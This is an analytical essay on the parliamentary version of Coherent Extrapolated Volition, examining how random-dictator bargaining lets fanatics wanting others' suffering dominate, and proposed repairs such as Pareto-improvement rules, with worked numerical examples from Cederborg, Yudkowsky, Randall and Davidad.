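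Newberry and Ord also claim that parliaments are better than sums at finding compromises. Suppose Ann values three options at 10, 1 and 6, and Ben values them at 1, 10 and 6. The third option, the compromise, has the highest total, 12, against 11 for each of the others. Doubling Ben's numbers gives his favourite the highest total, 21, against 18 for the compromise. In a parliament, if Ann's and Ben's delegates make no deal, each faces a lottery with equal chances of their best and worst options. Both prefer the compromise to that lottery, whether or not Ben's numbers are doubled. But if the compromise were worth only 5 to each of them on the original scale, both would prefer the lottery, which is worth 5.5.

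The baseline usually allows many deals, so the parliament also needs a way to choose among them. Bostrom, Newberry and Ord do not specify one. A well-known candidate is John Nash's bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the baseline. Rescaling one person's utilities multiplies all of these products by the same number, so it does not change which deal is chosen.

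Bargaining of this kind is closer to adding utilities than it looks. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a LessWrong post on ways to put utility functions on a common scale, notes that any outcome that cannot be improved for one person without making another worse off also maximises some weighted sum of utilities, apart from ties. When delegates can agree on lotteries, Nash's solution corresponds to weighting each person by 1 divided by her gain from the deal. The parliament therefore sets the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open, and these weights depend partly on the baseline. According to the same post, no such method can be immune to lying or unaffected by irrelevant alternatives unless it makes one party a dictator. Lying matters less if the AI can read people's wishes directly from their minds, but outcomes that nobody carries out can still affect the decision.

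The activists' concern for animals determines what they ask for, but the majority agrees to the bargain because it dislikes the world the activists would create if they ruled alone. If the majority valued that world at 0.9 instead of 0.5, it would expect 0.995 without a deal, and activists making up 5 per cent of the population could no longer end farming. A group therefore gets less protection if everyone else would be fairly comfortable under its rule. The bargaining rule also favours delegates whose preferred outcome involves other people suffering.

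## Why a few people who want to harm others gain power in the parliament

In the parliamentary version of CEV, the mechanism that lets a small group of animal activists end farming also helps people with worse aims. People whose ideal world consists of other people's suffering can ask for the largest concessions, because everyone else will give up the most to avoid that world.

### The fanatics and the heretics

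In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg imagines a tiny number of fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as possible. He assumes that everyone has a delegate who represents their interests perfectly. Any bad outcome must then come from the way the parliament combines people's wishes, rather than from a faulty extrapolation or a mistake in turning someone's wishes into a utility function.

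The fanatics act from moral conviction. Cederborg compares their view to the belief that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell, a belief he notes is common. They most want the AI to inflict the worst punishment it can devise, but they would give up a small chance of that for a large chance of a lesser punishment.

All delegates bargain as if a lottery among the votes decided the outcome. A fanatic's delegate therefore believes that a vote for the maximum punishment has some chance of bringing it about, and without a deal, that vote is her best option. The heretics' delegates believe this too, so they take the danger seriously. Uniting behind one candidate wouldn't remove it, because the fanatics' votes would still be in the draw. They have to persuade the fanatics' delegates to vote for something else, and those delegates will only vote for something that includes punishment, so both sides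 end up voting for the lesser punishment.

To see how bad the lesser punishment can be, let f, l and m be a heretic's utilities for her favourite outcome, the lesser punishment and the maximum punishment, and let p be the fanatics' share of the population. If all the heretics share the same favourite, her delegate prefers the deal when l is greater than (1 − p)f + pm, which is the same as

f − l < p(f − m)

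If a fraction p of people are fanatics, the lesser punishment can be up to p times as bad for a heretic as the maximum. With one fanatic per million people, heretics will accept any punishment less than a millionth as bad as the worst. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that she cares about them as much as possible, and gives each of them the most horrific treatment she can comprehend for 10¹⁵ subjective years. He thinks it very safe to assume that a powerful AI could devise something far worse. If so, under the bargaining rule the heretic counts as almost indifferent between this outcome and her favourite.

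This step is open to question because a person's utility need not keep falling in proportion as an AI adds more victims or more years. She may feel that both punishments are about as bad as anything can be. Utilities represent preferences between gambles, so her delegate will accept the deal only if she would accept the lesser punishment for certain to escape a one-in-a-million chance of the greater one. Cederborg's most extreme example therefore depends on people whose fear of the worst outcome has almost no limit. With more fanatics or a milder lesser punishment, the argument requires a much weaker assumption about that fear.

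The parliament actually carries out whatever gets the most votes, so the heretics would win if they all voted for a world they liked. Because they believe in the lottery, they fear the maximum punishment and agree to the lesser one, which the AI then inflicts for certain. Fanatics who insisted on the maximum punishment would do less damage, because they would make no deal and their few votes would lose, unless the heretics had scattered their own votes over many different worlds. In a comment under *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg writes that the people who dominate this parliament are those who can just barely be bribed.

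The argument depends on the fanatics being sincere. Suppose a man wants a galaxy for himself and has no wish to hurt anyone, but threatens to vote for hell unless he gets it. Without a deal, his delegate votes for his real favourite outcome, in which he owns the galaxy. The other delegates have no reason to offer him anything for giving up a vote he would never cast. Bluffs therefore fail under the random-dictator baseline, but a sincere wish for hell gets full weight. Someone who expected the AI's makers to use this procedure could gain by teaching himself to hate people, provided the hatred survived extrapolation.

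### Yudkowsky's calculation

Yudkowsky restated the objection with numbers in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. He supposes that 1 per cent of people genuinely want to create hell for everyone but themselves, and that an ordinary person's utilities are 1 for heaven, 0 for nothing and −100 for hell. The ordinary person would then be indifferent between nothing for certain and a gamble with a 100 in 101 chance of heaven and a 1 in 101 chance of hell.

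With the same resources, a hostile person can lower someone's utility by 100, while a friendly person can raise it by at most 1. Yudkowsky calls this asymmetry "negative skew". His argument also applies to people who hate no one but whose favourite projects happen to be terrible for everyone else.

If the other 99 per cent would all create heaven, an ordinary person's expected utility without a deal is

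0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

Having no resources is worth 0 to her, which is slightly better than what she expects without a deal. Her delegate would therefore let the hostile people have all the resources in the universe if they left her alone. Yudkowsky concludes that the hostile people could steal the entire future. If the same 1 per cent wanted all the resources but did not want to hurt anyone, she would expect 0.99 without a deal, so her delegate would give up at most a hundredth of what she could have.

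More generally, let p be the hostile share of the population and let hell be k times as bad as heaven is good. An ordinary person then expects

(1 − p) − pk

This is negative when p is greater than 1/(1 + k). If k is 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.99 per cent, so Yudkowsky's 1 per cent is barely enough. If hell is as bad as heaven is good, hostile people would have to make up more than half of the population. If k is a million, about 8,000 people out of eight billion are enough, and if k is greater than about eight billion, one person is enough.

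The formula assumes that an ordinary person would be as happy under another ordinary person's rule as under her own. If the others' favourite worlds are worth 0.5 to her on average, her expected value is (1 − p)/2 − pk, and the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 2k), or about 0.5 per cent for k = 100. People who disagree more about everything else are easier to threaten because they lose less by giving in.

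Rescaling a person's utilities does not change k, so the parliament gets no protection against hostile delegates from doing without a common scale.

In his review of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Martin Randall asked for a smaller example because some readers had focused on the 10¹⁵ years of torture. He suggested five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. In a version where each person is equally likely to decide the outcome, the other four each value cake at 1, no cake at 0 and a severe spanking at −5. If the sadist decides, he spanks them all. If anyone else decides, everyone gets cake. Without a deal, each of the four expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2, so they would give up all their cake to avoid the spanking. If they valued the spanking at −2, they would expect 0.4 and would give up at most 60 per cent of their cake. Randall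 thought a small example might be less frightening, but it shows that the problem doesn't depend on astronomical amounts of suffering.

### Which deal the parliament would choose

Yudkowsky's calculation shows that ordinary people would accept getting nothing if they had to, but it does not show that they would get nothing. They would also accept any better deal, and the hostile people have good reason to offer one, because without a deal they expect a 99 per cent chance that somebody else decides and nobody suffers.

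In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) distinguish two ways the outcome without a deal affects bargaining. It limits which deals are possible, because no party will accept less than it would get anyway. It also affects which of those deals the parties reach, because a party with little to gain from a deal has a stronger position. As in Nash's bargaining solution, they choose the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains, but they first raise each gain to the power of that party's weight. Their parties are moral theories, each weighted by the probability that a person gives it. If the parties are people who count equally, a group's total weight is its share of the population.

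The outcome in Yudkowsky's case depends heavily on the rule for choosing a deal. Suppose the hostile people value hell for everyone else at 1, owning all the resources without hurting anyone at 0.5, and everyone else's heaven at 0. Suppose that when the two sides divide the resources, each side's utility is proportional to its share. The hostile people's expected utility without a deal is 0.01, so they would accept as little as 2 per cent of the resources. The table shows an ordinary person's utility under four ways of choosing a deal.

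| How the parliament chooses | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people make a final offer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Nash's solution, with equal weight for each person | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Nash's solution, with equal weight for each side | 0.485 | 0 | 0 |
| Hostile people make a final offer | −0.01 | −9.01 | −99.01 |

Yudkowsky's conclusion corresponds to the last row. It also requires that the hostile people be able to make everyone else a take-it-or-leave-it offer. He writes that they "can demand" all the resources, but he doesn't explain why the others couldn't demand most of them back.

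Cederborg's argument has the same gap. He writes that the heretics can win over the fanatics only by agreeing to the lesser punishment, which he says could be almost arbitrarily bad. But fanatics who expect very little without a deal should be willing to settle for something much milder. Perhaps a small, united group could hold out more easily than billions of people who disagree. That would matter among human negotiators, but it is less clear why it would matter among ideal delegates. The parliament's designers did not specify how it chooses among acceptable deals, so it is unclear from the published description which row applies.

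The danger still grows with k in three of the four rows. In the last row, it grows because ordinary people accept worse deals as the alternative gets worse. Under Nash's solution, a worse hell makes avoiding it a larger gain for ordinary people, so extra resources add proportionally less to that gain. The same resources still add a lot to the hostile people's gain, so the product of the gains is largest when the hostile people get more. Once k reaches 9,801, ordinary people get nothing, even though they have 99 per cent of the weight.

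Cederborg made this point without a formula in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. He describes Bill, who believes that every other human deserves to suffer. If Bill wants the AI to inflict minor harm, he can ask only for something minor in return for changing his vote. The more harm he wants to inflict, the more he can ask for. Any group that wants the AI to hurt everyone else as much as possible has the biggest advantage.

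The first row of the table looks safe because the hostile people there will accept resources instead of suffering, but Cederborg's fanatics might accept only punishment. Suppose their satisfaction rises with the square root of the punishment, so that a ten-thousandth of the worst punishment gives them a hundredth of the greatest satisfaction. If they make up 1 per cent of the population, they will accept any punishment that is at least a ten-thousandth of the worst, and everyone else will accept up to a hundredth of the worst.

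If the worst punishment would lower an ordinary person's utility from 1 to −100, the mildest acceptable deal lowers it by only about 0.01. But if the worst punishment would lower it by a million, the mildest acceptable deal lowers it by 100, to −99, which is about as bad as the hell in Yudkowsky's example. Nash's solution with equal weight for each person leaves her at about −185, and a final offer by the fanatics leaves her at −9,999. Whichever rule the parliament uses, the harm increases in proportion to the worst that the AI could do.

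This result depends on the fanatics judging every punishment against the worst possible one. If a fixed, mild penalty satisfied them almost completely, the mildest acceptable deal would stay mild however large k became. Fanatics who want heretics to suffer as much as possible are probably closer to the first kind, but Cederborg does not say how their satisfaction rises with the punishment.

### Moral theories and people

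Newberry and Ord designed their parliament for one person's moral theories, and a theory gains no influence in it when its stakes are exaggerated. Fanatics would also gain nothing by doubling all their own utilities. But this protection doesn't help against them, because their power comes from how much everyone else would lose if they got their way.

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg accepts that one person's moral parliament could have the same flaw in principle. If she gave some credence to a theory on which her other theories ought to suffer as much as possible, its delegates would dominate the rest. He would be very surprised to find anyone with that combination of beliefs. But in a population of billions, some people certainly want to hurt others. A person can also stop believing in a theory she finds monstrous, whereas CEV includes every living person,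 however cruel.

Cederborg's comparison may understate how often the problem arises within one mind. A theory can cause the problem without referring to other theories, as long as it recommends something terrible by their standards. A woman might be 99 per cent confident in utilitarianism and give 1 per cent credence to a religious view on which unbelievers deserve endless torment. If she could create either heaven or hell for everyone, and her utilitarian delegates used Yudkowsky's numbers, they would expect −0.01 without a deal, just like Yudkowsky's ordinary people.

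Kira is protected mainly because she can't create hell. Her parliament was only choosing her dinner, and none of the dishes is bad enough for a small group of delegates to demand much in exchange for giving it up. A parliament that decides what a superintelligent AI will do has far worse options, so k can be far larger. Moving the parliament from one person to humanity therefore makes the flaw more serious, because it brings in people who want others to suffer and gives them a threat large enough to matter.

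### Yudkowsky's concession

In the same note on Arbital, Yudkowsky agreed that the objection was more than sufficient reason not to use a random dictator as the baseline for negotiation. He added that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. According to Cederborg, the parliamentary version had been fairly popular for years without anyone noticing the flaw.

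Yudkowsky's concession about the baseline comes directly after his claim that a few committed vegans should be able to protect animals, and he did not withdraw that claim. It is difficult to let the vegans keep this power without also giving it to people whose strongest wish is to hurt others.

Besides the baseline, Cederborg blames individuals' lack of influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* takes the point of view of Steve, an ordinary member of a population of billions, who has no meaningful influence of this kind because everyone else's wishes overwhelm his own. Cederborg argues that a rule giving each person such influence would prevent the fanatics from threatening the heretics with the maximum punishment. He addresses the argument to people like Steve, who would have to live with whatever the parliament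 decided. He does not claim that the parliament is objectively bad, and he admits that someone who hates all humans would have no reason to object to it.

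## Repairs that change the bargaining rule

Yudkowsky blamed the flaw on the random-dictator baseline, which can be replaced without changing which preferences count. The delegates could be told the truth, that the proposal with the most votes wins, or they could keep their lottery but choose only among outcomes that leave nobody worse off. Either change would stop a few fanatics from threatening everyone else with hell. But the first gives minorities no protection from majorities, and the second may leave the AI with nothing it is allowed to do.

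### Telling the delegates how votes are counted

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg notes that his thought experiment works only if delegates believe a lottery will decide the vote. One fanatic in a million can't win an ordinary vote, so nobody has to offer her delegate concessions to vote differently. Cederborg still rejects removing the belief in a lottery, because that would restore the power of a united majority, such as the 51 per cent who would mildly like to hurt everyone else.

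A majority can form even if its members have little in common. Suppose 100 people who hate nobody are dividing 100 units of resources. If 51 of them vote together and take everything, each gets about 1.96 units instead of the 1 unit an equal split would give, and the other 49 get nothing. The 49 could then offer two members of the majority 3 units each to change sides, which would leave about 1.92 for each of the 49. Another group could break up the new majority in the same way. No division is stable under majority rule, and nothing guarantees a minimum to the people left out when the bargaining stops.

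One compromise is to let delegates assume that large blocs win more often than their share of the votes suggests. With two blocs, for example, each bloc's assumed chance of winning might be proportional to the square of its votes. A hostile 1 per cent would then expect to win about one draw in 10,000. Hell would have to be 9,801 times as bad as heaven is good, instead of 99 times, before an ordinary person would give up everything to avoid it. A 51 per cent majority would expect to win only 52 per cent of the time, so it would still bargain.

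But the 5 per cent who want to end animal farming would also lose most of their power. They would win only about 0.28 per cent of the time. The majority would therefore expect a value of 0.9986 without a deal, and would refuse to give up farming, which it values at 0.01. Changing the odds weakens every small group with strong wishes, whether it wants to protect animals or punish heretics.

### Allowing only improvements for everyone

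The researcher David Dalrymple, known online as Davidad, suggests a different restriction in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023). He proposes to keep a superintelligent AI contained and take from it only plans for limited tasks, after checking them against a formal specification. He thinks these plans should come as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, by each person's own preferences. To find such plans, he would use Nash's bargaining solution with a random dictator as the baseline. He does not propose this as a version of CEV, which he considers a harder problem that his plan would give people time to work on.

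Cederborg objected in a comment that a few fanatics would dominate this bargain as well. Davidad replied that the random dictator would choose only among Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence. Hurting heretics would leave them worse off than in that world, so no dictator could choose it.

This proposal has two baselines. The Pareto baseline is the world that the rule uses to check whether anyone is worse off. The negotiation baseline is what delegates expect if they fail to agree, and it is still a lottery among dictators. If sᵢ is person i's utility in a world without superintelligence, the rule permits a proposal y only if

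uᵢ(y) ≥ sᵢ for every person i

Nobody ends up below sᵢ whichever delegate wins the draw, so how bad hell is no longer affects the bargaining. In Yudkowsky's example, if life without superintelligence is worth 0 to an ordinary person, she would expect at least 0.99 without a deal instead of −0.01. This assumes that heaven for everyone is permitted, but the hostile people can veto it if they consider it worse than a world without superintelligence.

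The protection also depends on what the world would be like without superintelligence and on who has a veto. If people are heading for disaster in that world, a miserable life may count as an improvement for them. Cederborg considers a rule that consults only two people, a fanatic who regards half of humanity as heretics and an altruist who cares about the average quality of life. The altruist would accept terrible lives for the heretics if everyone else gained enough. The heretics are safe only if they have vetoes too, so the rule has to consult everyone.

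### Nine heretics, one fanatic and twenty cakes

Martin Randall defended the restriction in the comments under *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. He imagined nine heretics and one fanatic, each of whom already has a cake. One button makes a cake and can be pressed 20 times. Another tortures heretics and can be pressed many times. A heretic's utility is the cake she gets minus the torture she suffers. The fanatic's utility is the cake he gets plus the heretics' torture, minus their cake.

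Randall proposes to give one new cake to each heretic and eleven to the fanatic. Each heretic gains 1. The fanatic gains 11 from his own cakes and loses 9 because of the heretics' cakes, so his net gain is 2. Everyone is better off, although Randall admits that the division isn't especially fair.

His division also matches what the delegates would expect from the restricted lottery. A heretic who won the draw could take ten cakes, but she would have to give the fanatic the other ten to keep him from losing. If the fanatic won, he could take all twenty. Each heretic therefore has a one-in-ten chance of gaining 10, an expected gain of 1, while the fanatic has a one-in-ten chance of gaining 20, an expected gain of 2. No permitted outcome is better for one of them without being worse for another.

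The heretics would do far worse without the Pareto rule, which replaces their torture with a cake. Suppose the torture button can be pressed 1,000 times for each heretic. A heretic then has a one-in-ten chance of gaining 20 and a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000, so she expects to lose 98. The fanatic expects to gain 884. If he got all the cakes, the delegates could agree on anywhere from 96 to 98 presses per heretic, and the AI would be certain to carry out that agreement.

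Randall thought that Pareto improvements would exist as long as the gains from an agreement outweighed people's desire to reduce each other's utility. He was encouraged that real-world fanatics and heretics already trade with each other. Even if the fanatic in Randall's example hated each of the heretics' cakes a thousand times as much as he liked his own, he would let them share a little less than a fiftieth of a cake in return for the rest. But the example assumes that enough cake can always compensate the fanatic.

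### A man who can't be bribed

Cederborg answered with a different Bob from the one who wants exactly one option and doesn't care about the others. This Bob thinks any powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics and is unethical if it doesn't. He would rather have no AI than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world, however much he personally gained from it. Cederborg also needs one person, Dave, whom Bob considers a heretic and who would strongly object to being punished.

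If an AI that decides humanity's fate punishes Dave, he is worse off than he would be without superintelligence. If it doesn't, Bob is worse off by his own preferences. The rule therefore forbids everything the AI could do, even if the other eight billion people would gain enormously. Bob's preference doesn't have to be infinitely strong for this to happen. If he valued the most he could gain from any permitted action at 10, and living under an unethical AI at -11, he would refuse every offer.

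Randall doubted that Bob would keep this preference after extrapolation, since heretics already go unpunished, Bob already tolerates trade that benefits them, and heresy might mean nothing to people who knew the true nature of the universe. Randall also argued that Bob's objection was only a means to some other end, because Bob would not object to an AI that punished nobody if there were no heretics. Cederborg replied that heretics go unpunished with or without the AI, but only one of those worlds has an unethical AI in charge, which Bob objects to for its own sake. Cederborg seems right on this point, because a preference can depend on whether heretics exist without being a means to anything else.

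Cederborg then argued that Bob's morality consists of common attitudes. Many people think that someone in a particular position, such as a firefighter who finds people in a burning building, has a duty to act. Many think that bad people deserve punishment and that it is wrong to get along with them. Many also care who holds power, apart from what they get out of it. He admitted that Bob is unusually bitter and inflexible and that some fanatics would back down when facing real danger, but one who didn't would be enough to cause the problem.

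Randall tried to write out Bob's position as five principles. Cederborg accepted two as values Bob holds, but rejected the other three because Bob's morality is simpler than they suggest. Bob sees one particular outrage and classifies the AI as unethical, much as people call a man a murderer whatever he does after the murder. Bob does not add up the AI's good and bad acts or apply a general rule about forbidden conduct. Cederborg thinks such a simple reaction is more likely to survive reflection than a chain of reasoning. This is plausible, because a simple reaction contains no inference that reflection could show to be faulty. But reflection can also weaken simple reactions, and neither Randall nor Cederborg cites evidence about Bob's.

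### Randall's estimates

Randall gave a 20 per cent chance that objections like Bob's would leave no Pareto improvements, which he thought was enough to justify more research. He then gave three reasons for thinking it unlikely:

- He put the chance that Bob's beliefs would not survive extrapolation at 20 per cent. Bob might discover moral facts that contradicted them, or find that they were incoherent.
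- He gave a 50 per cent chance that some Pareto improvements are compatible with Bob's beliefs. The parliament might create an AI that was unable to punish Dave and so had no duty to, or many human-level AIs that each improved the world without determining its fate.
- He expected, with 80 per cent confidence, that a parliament of minds who knew everything and had reflected for eternity would find some ingenious solution.

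He warned that these numbers were neither stable nor precise. For Bob to block everything, all three ways out must fail, and their chances of failing are 80, 50 and 20 per cent. If these were independent, the chance that all three fail would be only 8 per cent. The highest overall chance these figures allow is 20 per cent, which requires the other two ways out to fail whenever the parliament finds no ingenious solution. This is a reasonable reading, because a parliament that could use either of the others would have found its solution. Randall's optimism then depends almost entirely on the 80 per cent chance that the parliament finds one.

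Cederborg thought that cleverness would not help. A clever AI can find a permitted action that humans have overlooked, but if one person demands something that another refuses, no such action exists. The AI also has no goal of making the rule permit something, because the rule is part of what defines its goal. If delegates could use clever tricks to add options, the fanatics' delegates could do the same to bring punishment back. This is a good answer if Bob is exactly as Cederborg describes him. Real people's objections may be less exact, and a parliament might find an arrangement that a real fanatic had never considered and would not condemn.

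Cederborg also rejected the other two solutions. Learning that objective morality disagreed with him would change Bob's preferences only if Bob cared more about agreeing with it than about stopping the AI. Bob would see creating a successor that can't punish Dave as another way of letting Dave go unpunished. Creating many human-level AIs is also a decision about the fate of the world.

### An AI that does nothing

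Randall later realised he had misunderstood which world Davidad used as his Pareto baseline. If the baseline is a world without superintelligence, Bob is worse off as soon as the AI exists, even if it never acts or makes only a single cake. Randall now called Cederborg's argument "100% correct" for that baseline. The AI would find no permitted proposal and do nothing, and even Bob would be unhappy with the result.

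Randall suggested comparing proposals with what would happen if the AI existed but did nothing. Bob could then no longer reject a proposal on the grounds that the AI would exist, since it exists in the baseline too. He would also have to consider what the AI's makers, or someone else, would try next if it did nothing. Randall reasoned that if creating the AI was wrong, that wrong has already happened, and proposals should be judged by their effect on the future.

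Cederborg replied by describing Bob2, who shares Bob's morality but doesn't think something counts as a person in charge if it never acts. The table shows how the three men judge each possibility. Cederborg uses "dark future" to mean one in which bad people, or an unethical AI, gain control of humanity's path.

| | No AI | AI does nothing | AI acts but spares Dave | AI punishes Dave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
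| Bob | acceptable | dark future | dark future | acceptable |
| Bob2 | acceptable | acceptable | dark future | acceptable |
| Dave | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |

Under Randall's baseline, Bob2 vetoes any action that spares Dave, and Dave vetoes any action that punishes him. Cederborg argues that Bob and Bob2 differ in their values, so learning more facts would not make them agree about an AI that never acts. He expects a population of billions to include many people of both kinds.

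Randall found Bob2 much less convincing than Bob and thought his new baseline avoided the biggest problem. One reason to agree is that Bob2's veto depends on what Bob2 expects to happen if the AI does nothing. If another group would soon build an AI that also spared heretics, Bob2 would face a future he considers terrible either way and might lose nothing by letting the first AI act. But if he expected an accident to destroy humanity first, he could still veto everything, because someone with his values might prefer extinction to living under an AI they considered unethical.

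### Gregg and Jeff

Even a much worse Pareto baseline, which almost any action would seem to improve on, may not let the AI help anyone. Cederborg's example is a baseline that he says nobody would use, in which the AI makes everyone feel that they are on fire for as long as it can. Gregg and Jeff belong to incompatible religions, and every conceivable person is a heretic to at least one of them. Both refuse to let any heretic's life improve, so ending the feeling for anyone would make Gregg or Jeff worse off by his own preferences. The rule would therefore leave everyone, including Gregg and Jeff, feeling that they are on fire.

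Cederborg had also used Gregg and Jeff in his reply to Davidad, where the baseline was a world without superintelligence. Bob wants a say in what kind of AI governs the world, while Gregg and Jeff object to anyone else's good fortune, whatever causes it. Cederborg accepts that they would have to be far more extreme than Bob, perhaps because of a rare mental condition combined with an exceptionally rigid religious upbringing.

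Randall pointed out that an AI with septillions of stars within reach could choose among a vast number of actions. He expected many of these actions to be Pareto improvements unless some people had pathological preferences like Gregg's and Jeff's. Cederborg replied that the number of actions makes no difference when one person demands what another refuses. Randall cited survey evidence of malice and agreed that such preferences make it very likely that no Pareto improvement exists, so he looked for ways to exclude these preferences, either from the Pareto test or from the delegates.

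### How much the argument proves

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* makes the very strong claim that, for a large group, nothing a powerful AI could do, including nothing at all, is a Pareto improvement. This only requires that each possible action would leave at least one person worse off. Whether that is true of humanity after extrapolation is a question of fact, and the examples of Bob, Bob2, Gregg and Jeff don't settle it.

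The size of the population makes the claim easier to believe. If each of eight billion people independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping a preference like Bob's, the chance that at least one person kept it would be about 99.97 per cent. At one in a hundred billion, it would be about 8 per cent. But the chances are not independent, because the AI would extrapolate everyone by the same method. A method that removed the preference from one person might remove it from everyone who held it. Cederborg is right that changing most fanatics is not enough, but Randall's doubts about extrapolation make sense if they concern the whole method rather than one man.

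Economists speak of Pareto improvements without worrying about people who want others to be harmed. Cederborg imagines an economist being told that his policy can't be a Pareto improvement because it would make heretics' lives better, and some people want heretics to burn in hell. The economist would probably reply that economic policy isn't meant to satisfy those people. Economists can ignore them in practice, but an AI that followed Davidad's rule literally would have to give each of them a veto.

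If the rule permits nothing, the AI at first does nothing, which is far better than torturing people. Randall thought it important that CEV, if it failed, fail in this harmless way. The danger is that the AI's makers would then loosen the rule until it permitted something. Davidad had originally asked only for plans *as close as possible* to Pareto improvements. Cederborg predicts that a loosened rule would again give power to people like Bob who can just barely be bribed.

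Suppose the rule ignored objections from up to one person in a million, or 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. Bob could no longer block everything alone. But a fanatic who won the draw could choose an outcome that tormented any 8,000 people, and a small sect he particularly hated would have no protection. If he chose his victims at random, each heretic's risk would be a millionth of what it was without the rule. That is good protection if hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, but much weaker protection if hell is a billion times as bad.

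### Choosing a different threat

In bargaining theory, the outcome without a deal is called the disagreement point. John Nash's work of 1953 covers the case where each party first chooses a threat that it must carry out if the talks fail. When two parties can transfer utility on a common scale, and S is the most they can have in total, the first party gets

½(S + t₁ − t₂)

Here t₁ and t₂ are what the two parties would get if they carried out their threats. A threat that would reduce the first party's payoff by 1 and the second party's by 100 improves the first party's result by 49.5. Fanatics are in an even stronger position under the random-dictator baseline, because they would enjoy carrying out the threat.

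The random-dictator baseline has one advantage over the baseline of a world without superintelligence. The AI could hold the lottery, so there is always at least one outcome that every delegate would accept. An AI that already exists can't bring about a world in which nobody built it. Randall's do-nothing baseline also has this advantage, although doing nothing may be the only outcome that everyone accepts.

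Another possible repair starts from equal shares of resources and forbids people to use their shares to harm others without their consent. If an ordinary person's utility in Yudkowsky's example is proportional to the resources that she and others like her control, she would have a utility of 0.99 without a deal. The hostile 1 per cent could offer only their own resources, worth 0.01 to her, so she would accept at most 0.01 of harm in return, however bad hell was. Under the random-dictator baseline, she would accept a loss of up to 1.01 if hell were 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and about 10,000 if it were a million times as bad.

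Animal activists would keep much of their power. With 5 per cent of the resources, they could offer the majority something worth about 0.05, and the majority would lose only 0.01 if animal farming ended. The activists could therefore compensate the majority with about a fifth of their share. Equal shares distinguish the activists from the fanatics better than changing the lottery odds does, at least in this simple example.

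Harm is hard to define. In Cederborg's most extreme example, a fanatic might use his share to create and torture new minds that other people cared about, and the threat would return unless the rule forbade that too. Cederborg also discusses a related proposal by the researcher Andrew Critch to base the disagreement point on people's boundaries. Critch thought it might be possible to regard everyone as having implicitly agreed to this. Cederborg answers that Gregg and Jeff could never have agreed, because they reject any arrangement that improves a heretic's life. The designers would have to impose the boundaries without everyone's consent.

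## Which preferences invert another person's utility, and whether extrapolation removes them

Randall called people like Gregg and Jeff, who refuse to let any heretic's life improve, "utility inverters". To exclude such people's wishes, the AI's designers need a definition that a machine could apply. They also need to know how many of these wishes would survive extrapolation, because a filter would have little to remove if reflection made everyone kind.

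### Negative weights

A utility-inverting preference is a preference, held for its own sake, that another person's utility be lower. As an illustration, write person i's utility for an outcome x as

uᵢ(x) = vᵢ(x) + w·uⱼ(x)

Here uⱼ is person j's utility, and vᵢ covers everything else that i cares about. If w is positive, i wants j to get what she wants. If w is zero, he doesn't care whether she does. If w is negative, he would give something up to have her wishes frustrated, and his preference inverts her utility.

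In Randall's cake example, the fanatic's utility is his own cake minus the sum of the heretics' utilities, so he fits this formula with w = −1 for each heretic.

The size of w depends on the scales of the two utility functions. Doubling j's utilities, for example, halves w but leaves it negative. The designers could therefore tell whether a preference inverts another person's utility without putting different people's utilities on a common scale. They would need such a scale to compare the strength of two people's malice.

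The formula alone doesn't identify malice, because anyone's utility can be written this way with any w. Even a loving mother's utility can be written with a negative weight on her child's utility, as long as the remainder, v, includes enough concern for the child to outweigh it. The weight is meaningful only if v doesn't depend on j's utility. To find its sign, one has to compare two outcomes that are equally good for i in every other respect but differ in how good they are for j. If i prefers the one that is worse for j, w is negative.

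The definition also becomes circular when two people care about each other's utility. Suppose Ann and Ben each subtract the other's utility from their own. Then u_A = v_A − u_B and u_B = v_B − u_A, where v_A and v_B are how well Ann and Ben are doing in other respects. Substituting the second equation into the first gives v_A = v_B, so if v_A and v_B differ, no utilities satisfy both equations. One way to avoid this is to apply w only to the part of Ben's utility that does not depend on Ann's.

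Someone can oppose a cruel man without inverting his utility, that is, without giving it negative weight. If Ben's greatest pleasure is Carol's pain, someone who loves Carol will want to deny him that pleasure but might still be glad for him to enjoy himself in some other way.

Yudkowsky's note on Arbital describes a wider class of agents, "spoilants", which includes both those who prefer to invert other people's utility functions and those whose other aims happen to minimise them. For example, a man might want to fill the world with exact re-enactments of a famine because he thinks history is sacred. He would not mind if the cast somehow enjoyed it. He gives their utility zero weight, but his favourite outcome is close to the worst one for them, so he has as much power in the parliament as someone who hates them.

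Indifference to other people does not usually invert their utility. In Yudkowsky's example, a man who wanted all matter turned into statues would leave everyone dead, which is probably closer to nothing than to hell. A person without malice would be as dangerous as the fanatics only if their aim kept people alive in terrible conditions.

### The neighbour's garden

A man wants his neighbour to get rid of her garden, and his motive may be that he hates her enjoyment of it or that he wants his view of the sea back. If the only possible outcomes are that she keeps the garden and enjoys it or that she loses it, his preferences can't show which motive he has. He might give these outcomes utilities of 0 and 1 if he wants the view, or −1 and 0 if he hates her enjoyment. Adding 1 to the second pair of numbers gives the first, so he would make the same choices between the outcomes, or between gambles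 on them, with either motive.

Two more outcomes separate the motives.

| Outcome | Utility if he wants the view | Utility if he hates her enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Tall garden that she enjoys | 0 | −1 |
| No garden | 1 | 0 |
| Low garden that she enjoys | 1 | −1 |
| Tall garden that she doesn't enjoy | 0 | 0 |

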